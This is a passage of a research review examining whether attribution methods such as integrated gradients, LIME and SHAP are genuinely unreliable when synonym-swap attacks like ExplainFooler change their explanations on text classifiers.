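Atmakuri, Chheda and colleagues (2022) also found IG unstable under synonym swaps. In *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models*, they attacked it on the 872 sentences of the SST-2 validation set, using a RoBERTa classifier. They counted an attack as successful if the label stayed the same and the cosine similarity between the two attributions fell below a threshold. Synonym swaps succeeded on 67% of sentences, changing 1.6 words on average. Misspellings succeeded on 86%, and changes of grammatical form, such as tense or number, on 39.5%. The study has no random control, so its results don't show how much of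 this required a search.

Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022) ran the broadest test, reported in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*. Their attack, TextExplanationFooler, is similar to ExplainFooler and was developed at about the same time. They tested it on five datasets and six architectures, including BERT, RoBERTa and older network types. The explanation methods were IG, plain gradients and attention weights (the numbers that set how much each word contributes to the next stage of processing in some networks), but not LIME.

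TextExplanationFooler ranks words by how much the attribution changes when it masks each one, whereas ExplainFooler ranks them by the change in the prediction. TextExplanationFooler then tries 15 synonyms for each word and keeps the one that most lowers the correlation between the original and new attributions. The control picks both the words and the synonyms at random. The attack clearly outperformed this control on every dataset, model and explanation method. For integrated gradients and plain gradients, no architecture was significantly more robust than the others.

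Ivankay and colleagues also randomised each half of the attack separately. When the attack replaced words in random order but chose the best synonym for each, it worked almost as well as the full version. When it kept the proper order but chose synonyms at random, it did only slightly better than the fully random control. The choice of synonym therefore matters more than the order of replacement, so ExplainFooler's leave-one-out ranking is less of a handicap than it might seem. This also helps to explain why random selection, which keeps that ranking but picks synonyms at random, falls well short of the L2 search on SST-2.

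The altered texts also worked on models and explanation methods other than the ones they were made for, though less well. Ivankay and colleagues compiled fixed lists of replacements, such as "cinematographic" for "movie" and "decent" for "good". Applying these lists to new texts without querying any model still lowered the correlation between attributions.

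## Whether a changed attribution shows a faulty explanation

ExplainFooler's results count against IG and LIME only if the explanation method is to blame for the changed attributions. The full argument runs as follows:

1. The seed text and the perturbed text mean the same.
2. The classifier treats the two texts the same way.
3. A reliable explanation method gives similar attributions for texts that the classifier treats the same way.
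4. IG and LIME give clearly different attributions for the two texts.
5. Therefore IG and LIME are unreliable.

Sinha and colleagues give a shorter version of this argument. They write that the perturbed texts aim to be similar to the seed, "therefore sharing similar interpretations", which infers similar explanations from similar meaning and leaves out the classifier. Elsewhere they say it is unclear whether the model or the explanation method causes the fragility. Step 4 is well supported, at least for IG, so whether the conclusion holds depends on the first three steps.

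### Whether the texts mean the same

Some of the swaps that Sinha and colleagues print keep the meaning well, while others turn the text into nonsense:

| Model | Seed text | Perturbed text | Delta LOM | Confidence before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | it's a charming and often affecting journey | it's a alluring and often affecting journey | 0.31 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| RoBERTa | unflinchingly bleak and desperate | unflinchingly dreary and desperate | 0.45 | 1.00, 1.00 |
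| RoBERTa | it's slow very, very slow | it's slow very, very lent | 0.78 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| DistilBERT | unflinchingly bleak and desperate | unflinchingly dusky and depressive | 0.86 | 0.98, 0.66 |
| RoBERTa | it's a charming and often affecting journey | it's a dreamy and often effect nomad | 1.12 | 1.00, 0.98 |
| DistilBERT | it's a charming and often affecting journey | it's a beautifull and often afflicted rook | 1.22 | 1.00, 0.72 |

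"Lent" is French for "slow", so the embeddings evidently contain some foreign words. The two good swaps at the top change the attribution least. These are only a few examples, and most of the bad texts also contain more swaps, but they suggest that some of the largest changes come from texts that no longer mean the same thing as the original.

Sinha and colleagues checked the quality of their texts with perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so fluent texts score low. The original SST-2 sentences average 131, and the texts that ExplainFooler selected for DistilBERT average about 286. On AG News the average rises from 76 to about 240, and on IMDB from 39 to 65. They conclude that the quality is good because the selected texts are more fluent than the average candidate, which scores 353 on SST-2. That comparison shows only that the search did not favour the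 worst candidates. Perplexity also does not measure meaning, and the paper reports no human ratings of fluency or meaning.

Yangfeng Ji and Yanjun Qi, who co-wrote the ExplainFooler paper, had already worked with Morris and colleagues to collect human ratings for TextFooler, which takes its substitute words from the same embeddings. People rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, whether they agreed that the changes preserved a text's meaning. The question didn't ask whether the texts were "similar", because people may call two sentences similar just because they share most of their words. The average rating was 3.28, closer to "not sure" than to "agree". In one review, TextFooler had changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

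To bring the average up to about 4, Morris and colleagues had to raise the minimum cosine similarity to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences. A sentence threshold of 0.98 allows an angle of up to about 11 degrees between the two embeddings, compared with 60 degrees under ExplainFooler's threshold of 0.5. The word threshold affected the success rate of their stricter attack more than the sentence threshold did. On short film reviews, removing the word threshold raised the rate from 10.6% to 52.9%, while removing the sentence threshold raised it only to 28.7%. Sinha and colleagues do not give their word threshold.

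The rating of 3.28 may understate how well ExplainFooler preserves meaning. TextFooler tries to change the label, and reversing a text's meaning is a good way to do that, whereas ExplainFooler discards any text whose label changes. Texts with a single swap probably also keep more of their meaning than TextFooler's texts do on average. But checking the label only rules out swaps that change it, so "rook" can still replace "journey". Sinha and colleagues did not repeat their attack with the stricter thresholds. These might reduce the fragility less than they reduced TextFooler's success rate, since even randomly chosen swaps change attributions noticeably.

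Later work offers some evidence that it would. *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues, 2022) introduced TransformerExplanationAttack, which masks words and replaces them with a language model's predictions. The group's earlier attack, TextExplanationFooler, had changed "press the delete key" to "newspaper the delete key", apparently because "press" can also refer to newspapers. The new attack produced "hit the delete key". The correlation between the old and new attributions was 0.60 for "newspaper" and −0.05 for "hit", so the more natural substitution changed the explanation more.

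The new attack also takes account of how much the text has changed. It looks for the perturbed text that maximises

$$k(s) = \max_{\tilde{s}} \frac{d\big(A(\tilde{s}),\, A(s)\big)}{d_s(\tilde{s},\, s)}$$

where s is the seed text, s̃ is a perturbed text with the same label, and A gives the attribution. The top of the fraction measures how far the attribution has moved and the bottom how far the text has moved. "Hit" scores 30 and "newspaper" 1.1. Across most combinations of dataset, model and explanation method, k was 30–50% higher than with TextExplanationFooler when a sentence encoder measured the change in the text, and 50–150% higher when perplexity did.

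These scores should be read with some caution. The text distances are so small that reducing one by just 0.01, from 0.02 to 0.01, doubles k. A word that fits a gap also may not mean the same as the word it replaces. In a football report, the attack changed "ben vs. the streak" to "ben vs. the steelers" and "peek at the week" to "peek at the playoffs", yet the similarity score was still 0.97. Ivankay and colleagues used only automatic measures, so their study has no human judgements either. Still, examples such as "hit" and "dreary" make it hard to blame all of the fragility on bad paraphrases.

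### Whether the classifier treats them the same way

An attribution describes how a classifier processes a text. A classifier may process two texts differently even if every reader takes them to mean the same thing, so a changed attribution may still be accurate. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) make this objection in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, using ExplainFooler as their example. Attacks such as TextFooler work because small changes of wording can greatly alter how a model processes a text. ExplainFooler requires only that the label stay the same. This is a weak constraint, because in a two-class task a model that chose labels at random would give both texts the same label half the time.

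To test whether this happens in practice, Ju and colleagues needed a way to see a model's reasoning without using an attribution method, since the reliability of those methods was in dispute. They built a model whose first part selects some of the words in a text and whose second part predicts the label from those words alone. On SST-2, the model selected 20% of the words and reached 85.6% accuracy.

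Ju and colleagues then adapted TextFooler to look for synonym swaps that kept the label but changed the selection as much as possible. They measured the overlap between the old and new selections with the F1 score, which is 1 for identical selections and 0 for selections with no word in common. They counted a synonym as the same word as the one it replaced.

| Words changed | Average overlap (F1) on SST-2 | Sentences with no overlap |
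|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.32 | 31.8% |
| 20% | 0.18 | 50.5% |

The overlap was higher on MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. It was 0.43 to 0.52 with 10% of the words changed and 0.37 to 0.43 with 20%. When two selections share no words, the model must have based the same label on different evidence, so a faithful attribution would have to change.

The experiment shows that a model can change its reasoning while keeping the same label, but not that DistilBERT or RoBERTa did so in ExplainFooler's cases. The two-part model must either select or drop each word, and it selects only about two words in a ten-word sentence. A slight change in how it ranks words could replace both, whereas an ordinary classifier uses every word and can gradually change how much weight each one gets. Ju and colleagues also searched for the worst case and give no figures for randomly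 chosen synonyms.

Except for jumps caused by merging word pieces, any change in an IG attribution must come from some difference in the model's behaviour, because IG is a fixed calculation on the model's gradients. But IG collects those gradients along a line from the padding baseline to the real text, and the points in between are not texts that anyone would enter. The model might process the two real texts in much the same way and differ only at these artificial points. The change in attribution would then reflect a real difference that has little to do with the prediction, and the fault would lie with IG. LIME has a similar weakness, because it describes how the model responds to texts with words missing.

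### What the model's confidence reveals

The classifier's confidence gives a little more information than its label. These are the averages that Sinha and colleagues report for SST-2:

| Words changed | DistilBERT | Adversarially trained BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

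DistilBERT responds differently to the later texts than to the seed. In the "tedious film" example, its confidence falls from 0.98 to 0.57 over three swaps, which is close to an even split between the two classes. IG scores add up to the change in the model's output from the baseline, so if IG is explaining that confidence, their total has to fall by 0.41, and returning the seed's scores unchanged would be a mistake. But all the scores could shrink without changing how the words rank, so a fall in confidence does not by itself justify a fall in rank correlation.

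The change in attribution after the first swap in that example is harder to justify, because it is the largest and the confidence barely drops. RoBERTa's results are stronger evidence for Sinha and colleagues' argument. The model's average confidence stays at 0.98 on all three datasets, yet its IG rank correlations fall about as far as DistilBERT's.

A model's confidence can stay steady even if its reasoning changes. RoBERTa classifies "it's a dreamy and often effect nomad" with a confidence of 0.98. The word "affecting" is gone, so any support it gave to the positive label must now come from elsewhere, perhaps from "dreamy". An attribution that did not change here would be suspicious. RoBERTa's results are therefore the strongest evidence against the explanation methods when the new word is also a good substitute, as with "dreary".

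A more direct check would be to delete each word in turn from both texts and compare the effects on the prediction. If the attribution had changed but the effects of deletion had not, this would suggest that the explanation method was at fault. Sinha and colleagues compute these effects for the seed text but do not report this comparison.

Ju and colleagues warn against treating deletion as the truth about a model, because deletion is itself an attribution method. They compared three methods by altering the words each ranked highest and measuring how far the model's confidence fell. Leave-one-out did best when they deleted the words. Marg, which scores words by replacing them with likely alternatives, did best when they replaced the words. HEDGE did worst in both tests but best in one that used padding tokens, as HEDGE itself does. Deletion could still show whether the model's responses had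 changed between two texts, but not which attribution was correct.

### Whether a more robust model settles the matter

Ju and colleagues suggest testing explanation methods on models that resist adversarial texts, such as adversarially trained ones, and leaving out low-confidence predictions. Sinha and colleagues had already included an adversarially trained BERT, and its IG attributions were less stable than those of the other two models. At first sight, this seems to rule out the possibility that the attributions changed only because the classifiers were too easily confused.

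That model may not have been very robust, though. In an earlier experiment, Morris and colleagues added 7,382 TextFooler examples to a training set of short film reviews. The resulting BERT models were about as easy to attack as models trained on the original reviews alone, which contradicts what Jin and colleagues had found. Sinha and colleagues do not report how well their own BERT resisted attack after adversarial training. Its confidence falls more slowly than DistilBERT's but faster than that of RoBERTa, which had no such training.

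The remedy also has a weakness that follows from Ju and colleagues' own argument. Adversarial training of this kind rewards a model for labeling an altered text correctly, whatever evidence it uses. A model could therefore learn to keep its label by relying on other words whenever a swap weakens the first ones. Its predictions would then be more robust, but its reasoning would be less stable. The low correlations of the adversarially trained BERT would fit this account, but the experiment does not test it.

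Removing low-confidence predictions would have been easy and made the results more informative. It would have excluded "a occasionally exasperating flick", predicted with a confidence of 0.57, and kept "a sometimes exasperating film", at 0.97. Judging by RoBERTa's average confidence, most of its texts would probably have remained.

### Whether a reliable method must be stable

The third step in the argument is nearly true by definition, since a faithful method should describe two texts in the same way if the classifier treats them the same way. In practice, researchers rarely know how the classifier treats a text, so they use its prediction as a substitute. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call this the prediction assumption, which states that a model makes similar predictions if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, explanations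 should be similar for similar decisions and different for dissimilar ones. It follows that an explanation should stay similar when the input changes slightly.

Jacovi and Goldberg write that existing tests of explanations rely on the prediction assumption, but they do not present it as an established fact. Ivankay and colleagues rely on it when they write that fragile attributions violate it and so are not faithful. Ju and colleagues reject the part that matters here, which is that the same prediction implies the same reasoning. Accepting the prediction assumption in effect means accepting the second step of the argument.

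In *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat a drop in the consistency of attributions as a sign that the model reasons inconsistently, whereas ExplainFooler's results are usually taken as evidence against the explanation method. They used SHAP, an attribution method that averages a word's effect over many combinations of present and missing words, to measure how similar BERT's attributions were across SST-2 texts with the same label. Replacing about 20% of the words with synonyms lowered the similarity score from 0.110 to 0.095. They concede that the score also picks up noise from SHAP.

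Stability alone can't make an explanation method useful. A method that gave every word the same score, whatever the text, would be perfectly stable but useless. It would violate the other half of the prediction assumption, that explanations of dissimilar decisions should differ. ExplainFooler does not test that half.

A defence can train a model to have stable explanations by adding a penalty to the training objective whenever a synonym swap changes the attribution. If the model learns to treat synonyms alike, its explanations become both stable and faithful. But it might instead satisfy the penalty by reshaping its gradients, much as the facade network of Wang and colleagues did, and still base its predictions on the same unstable evidence. A defence therefore needs a separate test of faithfulness, because a higher rank correlation shows only that the attributions are more stable.

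Sakib and colleagues may have found attributions that are stable but not faithful. On the SST-2 test texts, RoBERTa's attributions had a higher stability score than BERT's (0.20 against 0.11). But hiding the five words that SHAP ranked highest lowered RoBERTa's confidence by only 0.0025 on average, compared with 0.02 for BERT. Both drops are so small for short film reviews that the explanations or the measurement may be faulty, and Sakib and colleagues suspect a numerical problem in RoBERTa's case.

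### The same disagreement over language models

Researchers who explain the output of large language models have not settled the question either. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, propose a method that scores how much each earlier word contributed to the next one by combining the flow of attention through the model, the curvature of the model's output and the effect of hiding each word. They count stability in its favour, reporting that HETA's scores vary less than those of rival methods under random noise in the embeddings, and that its word rankings agree more closely between the active and passive versions of a sentence.

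Pramanik and colleagues also report that HETA's results on three quality measures change by less than 1% when they vary settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its next word. The rival methods' results change by more than 2%. A faithful method should be stable when temperature changes, because temperature does not alter the model's internal calculation for a given text and next word. Rephrasing a sentence does alter that calculation, so high agreement between the two rankings is a merit only if the model uses the same evidence for both versions. The researchers do not test this directly, but HETA also comes first in their separate tests of faithfulness.

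A method called RISE starts from a different idea of what an explanation should capture. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, use it to score whole parts of a prompt, such as an instruction or a retrieved passage, and not single words. The score of a part Cᵢ depends on

$$I\big(C_i;\, T \mid C_{\setminus i}\big)$$

which is the information that the part gives about the model's output T beyond what the rest of the prompt already provides. If someone pastes in an exact copy of the decisive passage, neither copy adds anything to the other, and both score zero. The output may be the same as before, but the original passage has lost its whole score, exactly as the formula intends.

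Sengupta and colleagues accept that "rankings may change under paraphrasing when conditional dependencies change". They add that high stability can mislead, because a method may look consistent simply by spreading its scores over repeated passages. Yet when describing their experiments, they treat any change in attribution as instability if the output stays the same. By that rule, the zero score for a duplicated passage would count against their own method.
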